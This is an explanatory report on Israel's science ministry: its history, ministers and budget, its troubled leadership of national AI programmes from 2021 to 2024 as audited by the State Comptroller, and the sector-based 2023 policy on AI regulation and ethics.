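# Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology and its role in AI policy

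## The ministry since 1982: names, ministers and powers

Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, established in 1982, is a small government department that funds applied research, oversees the civilian space agency and manages scientific relations with other countries. In the early 2020s it also began leading national policy on artificial intelligence (AI), a role that has since moved to the Prime Minister's Office. The ministry has had seven names, and 27 people have headed it.

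### How Israeli ministries work

No party has ever won a majority in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, so every government rests on a deal between coalition partners. The partners bargain over ministries as well as policies, and they will split, merge or rename a portfolio if that helps to close the deal. In the cabinet of May 2020, for example, the Jewish Virtual Library lists Yizhar Shai of the Blue and White party as science minister, while his predecessor, Ofir Akunis of Likud, has Regional Cooperation. Another Likud politician is minister of Higher Education and Water Resources, two fields with no obvious connection. Lotan and Konstantini argue in *מבנה חדש לממשלה*, a study for the Israel Democracy Institute, that the country's exceptional number of ministries substantially harms the executive. Their proposed redesign still keeps ministers' roles flexible enough to accommodate coalition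 partners.

The cabinet acts largely through government resolutions, which are numbered decisions that bind ministries. They are not laws passed by the Knesset, so a later cabinet can replace them with new resolutions. One resolution gave the science ministry NIS 5 million (new Israeli shekels) in each of 2024 and 2025 to counter academic boycotts of Israel, according to the minutes of the Knesset science committee's session on 22 January 2025, *פרוטוקול מס' 56 מישיבת ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2025).

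### Names and ministers

Yuval Ne'eman, a physicist from Tel Aviv University and a member of the small right-wing party Tehiya, became the first minister in July 1982, with the title Minister of Science and Development. Some lists of ministers show his title changing to "Science and Technology" in October 1983, but this is doubtful because the Israel Science and Technology Directory's photo page, *Prof. Yuval Neeman*, still lists him as Minister of Science and Development in June 1984.

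Science shared its ministry with other fields for about nine years in total, with the arts from 1993 to 1996 and with culture and sport from 1999 and again from 2006. The journalist Yehuda Comforts, writing in 2007, traced the link with sport to Ehud Barak, prime minister from 1999. In his account, Barak understood that science mattered but could not let the ministry stand alone. Matan Vilnai, who became minister for the enlarged portfolio, then appeared far more often at matches and premieres than at research institutes. By 2007 the budget for all three fields was NIS 720.9 million, after a 10% cut across the government. Comforts called science the ministry that no minister wanted. His article is a polemic, but the turnover of ministers supports his claim, as six people held the post between July 2004 and March 2007, one of them for five days.

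"Space" was added to the ministry's name in April 2013 and dropped by May 2020, when Shai took over as Minister of Science and Technology, the title that Hayadan, an Israeli science news site, gave him at the time. "Innovation" was added in mid-2021. That spring, the government filled the post, which had been empty for months, by adding it to the duties of the culture minister, Hili Tropper. Ynet News' *Government names new ministers for positions vacated for months* still called the portfolio "Science and Technology". A new coalition took office on 13 June 2021 after a Knesset vote of 60 to 59, according to the Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 36th government of Israel* (2021). By 29 July, *Ministry of Science*, Hayadan's running archive on the ministry, was calling the coalition's science minister, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Technology, so the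 ministry was probably renamed in the coalition's first weeks. The reason for the change is less clear, though Shai had already used "innovation" as a slogan for the whole economy in an interview with Ovadia (2021), *Israel must transition from the Startup Nation to the Innovation Nation*.

| Name | In use from | Ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Science and Development | July 1982 | Yuval Ne'eman (1982–84), Gideon Patt (1984–88) |
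| Science and Technology | December 1988 | Ezer Weizman (1988–90), Yuval Ne'eman (1990–92), Amnon Rubinstein (1992), Shimon Shetreet (1992–93) |
| Science and the Arts | June 1993 | Shulamit Aloni (1993–96) |
| Science | June 1996 | Ze'ev Binyamin Begin (1996–97), Benjamin Netanyahu (1997) |
| Science and Technology | July 1997 | Michael Eitan (1997–98), Silvan Shalom (1998–99) |
| Science | July 1999 | Ehud Barak (1999) |
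| Science, Culture and Sport | August 1999 | Matan Vilnai (1999–2002) |
| Science and Technology | February 2003 | Eliezer Sandberg (2003–04), Ilan Shalgi (2004), Victor Brailovsky (2004), Matan Vilnai (2005), Roni Bar-On (2006) |
| Science, Culture and Sport | May 2006 | Ophir Pines-Paz (2006), Yuli Tamir (acting, 2006–07), Raleb Majadele (2007–09) |
| Science and Technology | March 2009 | Daniel Hershkowitz (2009–13) |
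| Science, Technology and Space | April 2013 | Yaakov Peri (2013–14), Danny Danon (2015), Ofir Akunis (2015–20) |
| Science and Technology | by May 2020 | Yizhar Shai (2020–21), Hili Tropper (2021) |
| Innovation, Science and Technology | mid-2021 | Orit Farkash-Hacohen (2021–22), Ofir Akunis (2022–24), Gila Gamliel (from March 2024) |

The ministry's ministers have served 30 separate terms in 44 years. Counting Gamliel's up to mid-November 2026, the terms averaged about 17 months, and half lasted less than a year. The gaps between ministers add up to more than two and a half years. Netanyahu and Barak each held the portfolio briefly while serving as prime minister.

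### The ministers of the AI years

Akunis served the longest single term on the list, nearly four years and nine months from August 2015. According to Tel Aviv University's *MK Ofir Akunis*, he had earlier overseen Israel's broadcasting authorities and served as deputy minister of environmental protection. Shai, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist, succeeded him in May 2020 and served for eight months.

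Farkash-Hacohen, a lawyer, was the first woman to run the electricity regulator, which she did from 2011 to 2016, and was then a partner in a law firm until her election to the Knesset in 2019, according to the Harvard Electricity Policy Group's *Orit Farkash-Hacohen*. In July 2021 she and Mansour Abbas, a deputy speaker of the Knesset, agreed on a five-year plan worth half a billion shekels to improve education and skills in Israel's Arab society. In December 2022, at the end of her term, the ministry opened a national centre to connect researchers with equipment and experts around the country. Hayadan's *Archives of the Ministry of Science* presents the centre partly as a response to findings by the State Comptroller, Israel's auditor of government bodies.

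Akunis returned as minister on 29 December 2022, according to *CV Ofir AKUNIS Minister of Innovation Science and Technology Israel* (2023), a profile from Austria's education and science ministry (BMBWF). He left in March 2024 to become consul in New York. Hayadan's *Gila Gamliel replaces Ofir Akunis as Minister of Science* (2024) reports that at the handover ceremony he listed among his achievements emergency grants to start-ups after war broke out in October 2023, restored scholarships and an earlier decision to give robotics top priority.

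Gila Gamliel, also of Likud, moved to the ministry because her previous one, the Ministry of Intelligence, closed that month. As the first minister for social equality, she had been responsible for Digital Israel, a programme for putting public services online, according to the World Economic Forum's *Gila Demri Gamliel*. At the handover she named three goals, first Israeli leadership in AI research and development, then bringing start-ups' technology into defence and widening access to science. She was still in office on 15 November 2026, after the October election, when Arutz 7's *מי מאיים על גילה גמליאל?* (2026) reported a request for more money to protect her.

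The directors-general, who run a ministry from day to day, changed nearly as often. Shai-Lee Spigelman started in 2020 and Hila Haddad Chmelnik in 2021, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's list of women in that job, *רשימת מנכ"ליות של משרדי הממשלה, 2003-2024*. Gadi Arieli followed under Akunis and stayed on under Gamliel.

### What the ministry does and what it costs

At the January 2025 committee session, the ministry's chief scientist, Avi Domb, described its role as linking two larger systems. The universities' budget committee pays for basic research, and the Israel Innovation Authority, the public body that funds industrial research and development, supports companies. The ministry tries to bridge the two by paying academics to do applied research that might later become a product. Domb said that only about 10% of Israeli researchers do any applied work and that the ministry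 wants to double that share.

Its main instrument is an annual national call for proposals. About 400 research teams send in short applications, the ministry asks some of them for full proposals, and unpaid reviewers from universities and venture capital firms judge those. The process takes about a year. One recent round in health and medicine drew 135 applications, of which 58 went on to the full stage and 26 won NIS 500,000 each for three years. Across all its calls, the ministry paid for 303 research projects and scholarships in 2024, according to the Knesset minutes. The national call accounted for roughly NIS 40 million and joint research with other countries for another NIS 30 million.

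The ministry also makes longer commitments. Since 1998 it has backed about 50 "knowledge centres", each of which collects data and expertise on a neglected subject, such as algae or autism, and must be open to every researcher in the country. Thirteen were still active in early 2025. The ministry is also responsible for the Israel Space Agency and for eight regional research and development centres, which Kooperation international's *Israel* places within the ministry's Science and Community Department, one of nine central divisions.

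The ministry has ties with about 40 countries and runs joint calls with around ten of them in a typical year. It requires a diplomatic agreement first, and each side then pays its own scientists. Italy, France, China and Britain have standing annual programmes with Israel, while research with the United States goes mostly through three binational foundations. The ministry also handles Israel's membership of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which costs about €22 million a year, and contributes to Israel's share of Horizon, the European Union's research programme. The war that began in 2023 has made cooperation harder. Japan suspended its activity with Israel for a time, and one ministry official told the committee that when a partner cites a lack of budget, it is difficult to tell whether the reason is money or politics. Contacts have continued, however. In September 2026, Comforts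 (2026) reported in *משרד המדע הציג לשגרירים ונספחים מדעיים את מפת החדשנות של ישראל* that about 120 ambassadors and science attachés from some 60 missions had attended the ministry's annual conference that year.

Domb put the ministry's budget at "about half a billion" shekels. Ynet News' *More money for defense, less for education and health* gives the 2026 state budget as NIS 699 billion. Even allowing for the different years, the ministry receives less than 0.1 percent of the state budget. Israel pays about NIS 1 billion a year to Horizon, twice the ministry's budget, though other ministries share that cost. The staff handling the grants is also small. Domb's division had seven scientific managers, all with doctorates, plus assistants.

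### What it controls

The minister's formal standing is higher than these sums suggest. According to an older official description in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Cabinet Ministries*, the ministry advises the whole government on science and technology, and its minister chairs the ministerial committee on the subject. But these roles bring little money, and other bodies hold much of the power over research.

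Domb told the Knesset committee that the ministry's national priority fields, which include AI, quantum technology, renewable energy and civilian space, were set by the National Council for Civilian Research and Development, an advisory body, together with the TELEM Forum, and not by the ministry itself. In TELEM, the ministry, the Innovation Authority, the Finance Ministry, the defence research directorate and the universities' budget committee pool money for research infrastructure. Membership is voluntary, so the ministry has to persuade its partners.

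The ministry also does not direct research elsewhere in government. Eight ministries have their own chief scientists, whose aims differ. The agriculture ministry's chief scientist, Michal Levy, told the same committee that her job was to use research to solve farming's problems, not to promote Israeli research. The science ministry brings these scientists together through a forum and matching funds. For 2025, it set aside about NIS 10 million and offered to match other ministries' spending on joint calls until the money ran out. The Finance Ministry had wanted to take over the chief scientists' budgets and create a single fund. Arieli said his ministry had resisted, arguing that any new fund should come with new money.

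The ministry's relationship with the Innovation Authority is the hardest to define. The authority grew out of the Office of the Chief Scientist in the Economy Ministry, which still had a chief scientist in 2017. Responsibility for the authority later passed to the science ministry. In March 2024 Akunis listed an increase in the authority's budget among his achievements, which suggests that the move had happened by then. In January 2025 Domb described the authority as part of the ministry, but added, "but it is an authority". The authority makes its own funding decisions through its own committees. Domb sat on all the main ones, so the ministry had a say in their decisions but did not control them.

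### Cuts under Gamliel

Space and the regional centres are the areas where the ministry most clearly has sole responsibility, and both ran into trouble under Gamliel. Avi Blizovsky (2026), in *משרד המדע בתקופת גמליאל*, a critical review on the Hayadan site five days before the election, reported that the space programme's budget had fallen by about 77% in three years and that the space agency had gone many months without a permanent director. The vacancy came after February 2025, when the attendance list in the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 59 מישיבת ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2025) still listed Uri Oron in that role. The regional centres, in the north and south of the country, had warned that salaries were going unpaid.

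Blizovsky's election-day summary, *בחירות בישראל לשנת 2026* (2026), credits the finding on the space budget to an investigation by the television news company N12, so the two articles do not independently confirm the 77% fall. The fall is also only in the space programme's budget, so it is weak evidence about the ministry's budget as a whole.

Ministry officials had described that wider budget more positively in January 2025. Arieli told the Knesset committee that Gamliel had fought to recover much of the money lost in the government's across-the-board cuts of 2024, and Arieli's chief of staff, Hadassa Getstein, said they had succeeded in reversing the cut. Arieli also mentioned a new development centre in the south with around NIS 150 million in funding. They spoke 21 months before Blizovsky's review, so their statements are not a response to it.

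## How the ministry was given the lead on AI, and what it did with it, 2018–2024

The ministry was given the lead on AI in August 2021. Two groups of experts had already asked for far more money than any government later provided. The fullest account of these years is the State Comptroller's Hebrew audit, *ההיערכות הלאומית בתחום הבינה המלאכותית* (2024), which includes replies from the audited bodies.

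| Date | Step | Decided by | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | National Initiative published | Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania, at the prime minister's request | NIS 10 billion sought, none approved |
| December 2020 | Berry committee's plan | TELEM Forum | NIS 5.26 billion sought |
| August 2021 | Resolution 212 | Cabinet | Up to NIS 550 million for 2021–23 |
| July 2022 | National AI programme | The ministry | About NIS 2 billion estimated, none approved |
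| February 2023 | Resolution 173 | Cabinet | Up to NIS 500 million for 2023–26 |

### Two expert plans

In May 2018, on Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's orders, the head of the National Security Council asked two professors, Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania, to draw up a national technology plan. The two had already written a similar plan for cybersecurity, according to Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*. Their National Initiative drew on hundreds of volunteer experts and aimed to put Israel among the world's top five countries in core technologies within five years. They asked for NIS 2 billion a year from 2021 to 2025, half of it new money and half from the roughly NIS 10 billion a year the government already spent on civilian research. They also wanted a dedicated administration in the Prime Minister's Office to run the programme.

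Netanyahu saw a draft in May 2019, but the plan never came before the cabinet. That month, on the advice of lawyers in the Prime Minister's Office, the Security Council decided that the work could not continue under that office because of problems in approving many of the people chosen for it. The experts finished the plan as a private academic project, and repeated elections and then the pandemic delayed its publication until September 2020. The council was supposed to turn their recommendations into a proposal for the cabinet, but the State Comptroller found that it had never set up the team to do this. The council replied that it had done the preparatory work anyway and that Resolution 212 was the result.

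Meanwhile, the TELEM Forum was preparing a rival plan. According to the Security Council, the forum made clear in January 2020 that it wanted something narrower and easier to carry out. The next month its chairman appointed a committee led by Orna Berry, a former government chief scientist who also headed the National Initiative's subcommittee on computing and quantum technology. In December 2020 the committee recommended spending NIS 5.26 billion over five years. About NIS 1.9 billion would pay for infrastructure, including a supercomputer, while universities, industry and defence would each get a little over NIS 1 billion.

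The committee did not address data education in schools or who should manage the programme. Ben-Israel and Matania objected that research infrastructure was only one part of what Israel needed. The TELEM Forum approved the recommendations that month, but the cabinet never debated the full plan.

### How the ministry got the mandate

In May 2021 the Security Council concluded that one ministry had to take responsibility for AI. It recommended the science ministry because it considered science Israel's main strength in the field. Orit Farkash-Hacohen, who became minister the following month, asked for the role at a July meeting with the head of the council. He said that the prime minister would have to decide and that the alternative was an administration in the Prime Minister's Office. He suggested that she ask the prime minister to propose a resolution.

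The English abstract of the State Comptroller of Israel's audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dates this agreement to July 2022 in one passage and to 2021 in another. The full Hebrew report supports 2021. July 2022 is probably a translation error, because the corresponding Hebrew sentence gives it as the date when the ministry produced its programme.

It is less clear what was agreed. In May 2024 the Security Council told the auditors that the ministry was to have overall responsibility for managing the national programme and coordinating the government's work on AI. But the points the audit lists from the July 2021 meeting do not go that far, and leave the decision to the prime minister.

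Resolution 212, which the cabinet adopted on 1 August 2021, was also more limited. It gave the minister the lead on policy for regulation, data, ethics, international civilian cooperation and the use of AI in public services, along with any other subjects agreed later. She also had to draw up a national plan, and a team under her director-general had 180 days to make recommendations. Two weeks earlier, Resolution 129 had given the ministry its present name and the Economy Ministry's powers over the Innovation Authority.

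Resolution 212 approved a first phase of Berry's plan, worth up to NIS 550 million, about a tenth of what her committee had sought. The TELEM members would pool the funds and oversee them through a steering committee, and a manager at the Innovation Authority would run the work. The ministry, which was responsible for policy and for writing a plan, was therefore only one of several partners in the spending.

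### The programme that stopped

The ministry set up its inter-ministerial team in February 2022, after the 180 days had run out. The team worked for about four months, and Farkash-Hacohen launched the national programme in July. The programme set numerical targets for research, industry and public services, and called for detailed action plans in the first half of 2023 and yearly reviews from 2024.

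The director-general at the time told the auditors that the programme would cost about NIS 2 billion. She said the ministry had worked out the estimate with the Finance Ministry and presented the programme to the finance minister, but the Knesset dissolved before they could settle a budget. But in March 2024 the Finance Ministry told the auditors that it was not familiar with the programme.

The ministry circulated the text in January 2023, a few weeks after a new government took office with Ofir Akunis as science minister. The English abstract describes this as official publication, but according to the Hebrew report, the ministry sent the text to its partners and other government bodies and later called it an internal document. In August 2024 the ministry added that the team had never formally approved it. The Innovation Authority told the auditors that the partners had disagreed about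 goals, methods and funding, and that the draft contained targets that the bodies legally responsible for the work had not accepted. It also said that many of the draft's chapters had been included in the next round of funding.

That round was Resolution 173 of 24 February 2023, which approved up to NIS 500 million for research, for shared tools and infrastructure for industry, and for AI in public services. It also directed the ministry to set up a knowledge center on AI policy. The two phases totaled about NIS 1 billion, a fifth of the Berry committee's figure and a tenth of the National Initiative's. *National strategies and programs for artificial intelligence* (Goldschmidt, 2024) compared seven countries for the Knesset and found that Israel had not yet drawn up a third phase. Farkash-Hacohen, by then chair of the Knesset's subcommittee on AI, had requested the study.

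The State Comptroller disputed that all this amounted to a national programme, and has the better case. The TELEM Forum's two phases left out the Education Ministry entirely, and the science ministry itself told the auditors in September 2023 that Israel had no approved national programme. The Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy*, however, treats Resolution 173 as the adoption of one, and the TELEM Forum told the auditors that its two phases were the national programme.

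### The audit of November 2024

Between June 2023 and March 2024, the State Comptroller's staff audited the science, defence and finance ministries, the Innovation Authority, the universities' budget committee and the National Security Council, with further checks at the National Digital Agency. The Comptroller concluded that after the change of government the science ministry had stopped leading on AI at the national level and had limited itself to particular areas, that no other body had taken overall responsibility, and that the 2022 programme was a "dead letter".

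The ministry's replies changed over time. In September 2023 it said the government was a decade behind where it should have been. In March 2024 it argued that it was handling only the subjects Resolution 212 had assigned to it, and that any body with wider duties would need resources to match. By October 2024, under Gila Gamliel, it had set up an AI division and promised an updated national plan for the first half of 2025.

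Resolution 212 partly supports the March reply, since it lists specific subjects. The ministry had also been active in some of them. In August 2023 the ministry and the National Digital Agency invited government bodies to propose AI projects, and they chose nine in March 2024. But the resolution also required a national plan and yearly progress reports to the cabinet, so the reply does not answer the main charge.

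### The fall in the rankings

The State Comptroller linked these failures to Israel's decline in international rankings. In the Tortoise index, which compares countries' investment, innovation and use of AI, Israel fell from fifth place in 2020 and 2021 to seventh in 2023 and ninth in 2024. In a ranking of governments' readiness for AI by Oxford Insights, a consulting firm, Israel dropped from 20th in 2022 to 30th in 2023.

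The ministry told the auditors that Israel had stayed in the top ten of all the leading indices, but the Oxford figure alone shows that this was wrong. Still, the rankings are weaker evidence against the government than the audit suggests. Israel ranked 12th in the Tortoise index when it began in 2019 and 9th in 2024, even though the number of countries had grown from 62 to 83. Between 2023 and 2024 its rank for government strategy rose from 47th to 32nd, while its overall rank fell and its rank for "operating environment" dropped from 23rd to 65th. Goldschmidt could not tell whether Israel had ranked 47th because of the strategy's content or because the strategy was unpublished.

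Israel's private sector is stronger in AI than its public sector. Stanford University's 2024 index ranked Israel first in the world for concentration of AI talent and fourth for private investment over the previous decade, while the Tortoise index ranked it 26th for infrastructure. The security think tank INSS (2025) similarly contrasted Israel's top-ten rank for business investment with the State Comptroller's findings.

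### Where the money went

The first phase was due to finish at the end of 2023. By then the partners had committed 40% of the approved budget.

| Field | Approved (NIS million) | Committed by end of 2023 (NIS million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 270 | 30 | 11% |
| People | 62 | 34 | 55% |
| Language processing | 180 | 138 | 76% |
| Whole first phase | 550 | 220 | 40% |

The three fields add up to less than the total partly because NIS 550 million was a ceiling. The partners' agreement of November 2021 was for NIS 517 million, which would put the share at about 43%. The amounts are also signed commitments, and work worth tens of millions of shekels was still unfinished or had not begun. The Israel Tech Policy Institute noted around the end of 2023 that the Prime Minister's Office still listed the budget for Resolution 212 as unallocated, but the audit shows that this listing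 was out of date or incomplete.

Computing accounts for NIS 240 million of the NIS 330 million shortfall. The original plan was for a single supercomputer, but in February 2023 the TELEM Forum split it into three projects, fearing that one expensive machine would be obsolete within a few years. The defence research directorate was responsible for the largest task, a facility for training big AI models. It told the auditors that its negotiations with suppliers had failed in 2023 and that the amount of hardware needed had changed dramatically since 2020. In February 2024, after war broke out, the forum handed the job to the Innovation Authority. Farkash-Hacohen called the delay unreasonable. The authority eventually provided a supercomputer, but Globes reported in August 2026 that the machine had a budget of only NIS 160 million and was too small for industry and universities.

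The money for researchers and students went mainly through the universities' budget committee. The budget committee did not use about NIS 24 million meant for hiring academics or NIS 20 million meant for research grants, and it awarded about 50 scholarships where Berry's committee had wanted about 1,000 a year. It argued, fairly convincingly, that universities already wanted to hire AI researchers but could not find enough candidates, and that researchers could apply for grants elsewhere. The TELEM Forum and the Innovation Authority added that only about 1,000 students a year completed relevant research degrees in Israel, so meeting the scholarship target would have meant funding nearly all of them.

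Language processing did best, though its share depends heavily on one contract. On 31 December 2023, the last day of the first phase, the defence research directorate signed a NIS 37 million agreement with an international company for a Hebrew and Arabic language model. Without that agreement, the share would have been 56%. The directorate told the auditors that advances in generative AI had forced it to change the design several times, and that it had collected more than 50 billion words of text in the meantime. Globes reported that the project was shelved when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but the date of the contract makes that unlikely, at least for the whole project. The science ministry's own research calls in this field produced five projects worth about NIS 1.8 million in total.

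The TELEM Forum expected commitments to reach NIS 520–530 million by the end of 2024. If they did, most of the money was only delayed.

### Why so little happened

Elections explain some of the delay. Israel had no approved budget in 2020 and for part of 2021, which is why the TELEM Forum asked for a small first phase. But the governments of 2021 and 2022 both approved money for AI within about two months of taking office. The longer delay came after approval. The partners took three months to sign their agreement for the first phase. The second took about 19 months, from February 2023 to September 2024, under the same government. The war can explain only part of that delay, because it began more than seven months after Resolution 173.

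The change of minister seems a better explanation for the end of the 2022 programme, which the ministry dropped just as Akunis replaced Farkash-Hacohen. But Farkash-Hacohen's draft policy on AI regulation survived the change, and Akunis published the final version in December 2023. The programme was more vulnerable because it had no budget and the bodies that would have to carry it out had not agreed to it.

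The State Comptroller also pointed to the management of the two phases, which the partners ran voluntarily and without budget powers. The defence research directorate, itself a TELEM member, complained of enormous bureaucracy and said a central budget would have sped up its contracts. The forum replied that working in phases was a strength because it could adjust its plans as the technology changed. This management structure probably slowed the work, but language processing reached 76% under it, so it cannot be the main reason computing reached only 11%. The Finance Ministry blamed slow execution rather than the size of the budget, which is plausible because the first phase left most of its money uncommitted.

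On this evidence, the ministry was mainly responsible for the missing national plan but much less so for the unspent money, most of which other bodies held. The State Comptroller wanted the ministry to finish the plan it had begun in 2022, and the cabinet to revisit the matter if the ministry departed from Resolution 212. The National Initiative's chair, by contrast, told the auditors in April 2024 that he still wanted an administration in the Prime Minister's Office, with about half the budget the Initiative had originally sought.

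## The 2023 policy on AI regulation and ethics: who wrote it and how it works

The ministry never completed its national plan, but it carried out another part of Resolution 212. In December 2023 it published Israel's first policy on AI regulation and ethics, which it wrote with the Ministry of Justice. The 2023 AI Policy leaves it to the regulator of each field, such as banking or health, to decide whether that field needs rules for AI. The policy concerns AI in private companies and creates no new legal duties.

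### From draft to policy

The draft, a white paper of more than 110 pages, came out near the end of Orit Farkash-Hacohen's term as minister. Sources date it to either 30 October or 17 November 2022. The October date is on Farkash-Hacohen's letters at the front of the white paper, and the November date is in the ministry's English summary of the final policy, *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The draft was probably public by the end of October, because the web address of the ministry's announcement contains the date 31 October. The ministry may have counted from the formal start of the consultation in November, but this is a guess.

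Farkash-Hacohen invited comments from academics, industry, civil society groups and the public. The Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank, sent a 17-page reply on 24 December, five days before Ofir Akunis replaced her. In it, Shwartz Altshuler, Cahane and colleagues (2022) praised the white paper as thorough but opposed its main recommendations.

The final version took another year. Akunis endorsed it on 13 December 2023, according to the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals. The two ministries published it on 17 December, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service, and the Israel Tech Policy Institute's primer. The final text keeps the draft's principles and adds to them, according to *A final version has been published of the Israeli Government's document* (2023), a client note from the law firm AYR. For example, the draft only called for developers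 and users to consider the need to inform people affected by AI decisions, while the final policy lists what those people should be told in appropriate cases.

### Who did what

The science ministry ran the project under Resolution 212. Much of the legal expertise came from the Justice Ministry's Economic Law Department, headed by Meir Levin, a deputy attorney general. Tom Dan, a deputy director-general at the science ministry, coordinated the draft with Yosef Gedalyahu, a lawyer in Levin's department. By December 2024 Gedalyahu had moved to the science ministry as senior manager for AI regulation and policy, according to the attendance list in the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 164 מישיבת הוועדה לענייני ביקורת המדינה* (2024).

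Amit Ashkenazi, a former legal adviser to the National Cyber Directorate, also played a central part in writing the policy. In an article on the draft, the lawyer Amir Cahane compared it to a pending cybersecurity bill, which also relied mainly on existing regulators, though with more central control. Ashkenazi's involvement may help explain the resemblance.

The Innovation Authority had a smaller role. The drafters consulted it, and the white paper acknowledges the help of some 20 people, including Ziv Katzir, who was running the authority's national AI programme by 2024. The authority would also have a seat on the committee overseeing the policy. Its main work on AI, the research and infrastructure programme, was separate from regulation.

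### The seven challenges

The policy begins with seven problems that AI raises in the private sector. It calls them "challenges" rather than risks so that regulators will also consider AI's benefits.

| Challenge | Risk | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Biased data, or stand-ins for ethnicity such as a postcode, produce unequal results on a large scale | AI can also reduce existing discrimination |
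| Human oversight | Harmful decisions and errors go unnoticed | Much of AI's value comes from automation |
| Explainability | Nobody can tell whether a decision was arbitrary or wrong | Explanations can be costly, technically difficult and a threat to trade secrets |
| Disclosure | People do not know that they are dealing with AI | Some companies have reasons to hide it |
| Reliability and safety | Systems fail, or outsiders manipulate them | Developers usually have their own reasons to prevent this |
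| Accountability | Liability law assumes that a person acted | AI companies work in many sectors, so one approach may not suit all |
| Privacy | Developers reuse personal data collected for another purpose | Training needs large amounts of old data, which privacy law may require companies to delete |

Existing law already deals with some of these problems. Contract, tort, consumer protection and privacy law apply to AI, and fields such as banking and medicine have their own rules. The drafters therefore wanted new rules only where existing ones leave a gap or lead to a socially undesirable result.

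### The regulatory principles

Six principles guide regulators in deciding on new rules. The most important is sectoral regulation, under which each regulator makes the rules for AI in its own field. The drafters preferred this to horizontal legislation, a single law that covers AI in all fields, as in the European Union. The white paper rejected such a law only "at this stage", and the final policy calls for periodic checks on whether Israel needs one, including for problems that several sectors share.

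Regulators should also keep their rules as consistent as possible with those of leading countries and international organisations. According to the white paper, rules unique to Israel could keep foreign AI systems out of the country. Third, rules should match the risk of each use, so a system that recommends films would not face the same requirements as one that makes medical diagnoses. Before setting rules, regulators should consider the benefits of the use and any safeguards already in place.

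Under the policy, regulators should introduce rules gradually and experiment with them because the technology changes quickly. For example, they could use pilot projects or regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under relaxed rules. Where possible, they should choose soft regulation, meaning non-binding tools such as ethical principles, voluntary standards and self-regulation. They should also work with industry, academics, civil society and the public, paying particular attention to small and medium-sized companies.

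### The ethical principles

The policy also contains six ethical principles, adapted from those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Resolution 212 had already named the OECD's 2019 principles as a model.

- AI should promote growth, sustainable development, social well-being and Israeli leadership in innovation.
- Developers and users should respect the rule of law, fundamental rights and the public interest, especially human dignity and privacy.
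- They should consider the risk of bias and discrimination, as well as AI's potential to promote equality.
- In appropriate cases, people should know when they are dealing with AI or when it affects a decision about them, and should receive an understandable explanation.
- Developers and users should take suitable measures to keep systems reliable, secure and safe throughout their life cycle.
- Developers, operators and users should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for following the other principles.

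Human oversight, one of the seven challenges, has no principle of its own. Cahane connected the added emphasis on Israeli leadership to the country's recent law on regulation, which he reads as treating growth and innovation as core reasons for making rules.

### What the policy leaves out

The policy does not cover the government's own use of AI, including in decisions about welfare benefits, taxes or policing. These uses can affect people's rights more directly than many private ones. According to the English summary, the government was developing a separate policy for the public sector.

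The policy also left two overlapping kinds of AI for later work: foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems that companies adapt to many tasks, and frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Postponing them was understandable in the white paper, which appeared about a month before ChatGPT. The omission is more serious in the policy, which came out a year after ChatGPT, because a general-purpose model does not belong to any one sector.

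### The regulators, the center and the committee

The IAPP describes the structure as three layers. The bottom layer is the existing regulators, which keep their present powers and are responsible for any enforcement. The middle layer is the AI Policy Coordination Center, an expert body that belongs to the science ministry and works with the Justice Ministry's Economic Law Department. The top layer is a steering committee of senior officials that guides the center.

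The center's staff would be civil servants with expertise in technology, law, regulation and international relations. They would have seven tasks:

- helping regulators to decide whether they need rules for AI, and to write them
- coordinating regulators so that their rules do not overlap or conflict
- leading work that involves several sectors, and updating the policy
- advising the government and monitoring how it carries out the policy
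- leading Israel's participation in international work on AI rules and standards
- publishing information and tools for regulators and companies
- setting up forums for discussion with industry, academics and civil society.

One of the planned tools is a common method for assessing risk, which companies could adopt voluntarily. The center would also help regulators survey how companies in their fields use AI. The 2023 policy calls for regulators to begin this survey immediately, so that they would base any new rules on actual uses.

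A senior official of the science ministry would chair the steering committee. The other members would come from the Justice and Finance ministries, the Regulatory Authority, the Privacy Protection Authority, the National Digital Agency and the Innovation Authority. The banking and health regulators would not have seats but could join a separate forum of regulators. The committee would advise on the center's yearly work plan and recommend a national AI strategy to the minister, according to the ministry's announcement in Hayadan's *Israel adopts international principles for innovation and responsible use of artificial intelligence*.

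In Section 3 of Resolution 173, which predates the final policy, the cabinet ordered the science ministry to establish the center with the Justice Ministry's support. But neither the center nor the committee can make a regulator act. As the IAPP points out, the center's tasks don't include making decisions, and the committee only advises.

### How the policy would apply to a bank loan

Suppose a bank trains a machine-learning model on data about past borrowers and uses it to approve or refuse loans. The Supervisor of Banks, who already regulates the bank, would be the one to act. With the center's help, the supervisor would find out how banks use such models and whether existing law already deals with the risks.

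If it did not, the supervisor would weigh the possible harm against the benefits. The model might use postcodes as a proxy for ethnic origin or income, but it might also avoid the prejudices of human loan officers. The bank might have collected some of the data for a different purpose. The supervisor would consider whether an employee should check refusals, what other countries require, and whether a voluntary standard or a pilot would be enough. The Justice Ministry's Economic Law Department has published a separate report on AI in financial services, so the supervisor would have more guidance than most regulators.

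The bank might tell the customer that it used AI in the decision and give an understandable explanation of the refusal. If a chatbot handled the application, the bank might disclose that too. But the policy recommends these disclosures only "to the extent possible and in appropriate cases". The importance of the loan to the customer would favour an explanation, while the bank's trade secrets and the limits of the technology could count against one.

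The policy does not require the supervisor to issue rules, or the bank to reveal that it uses a model, explain a refusal or let a person review it. The customer could not sue the bank merely for ignoring an ethical principle. The drafters also did not want courts to use the principles as a guide to interpreting other laws. The bank would still have to obey existing privacy, discrimination and consumer law, and any binding rules from the supervisor.

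### Legal standing

The policy's ethical principles are deliberately non-binding, but when Akunis adopted the policy, he said he would seek a government resolution approving it and directing regulators to follow it. Such a resolution would have bound ministries but not companies.

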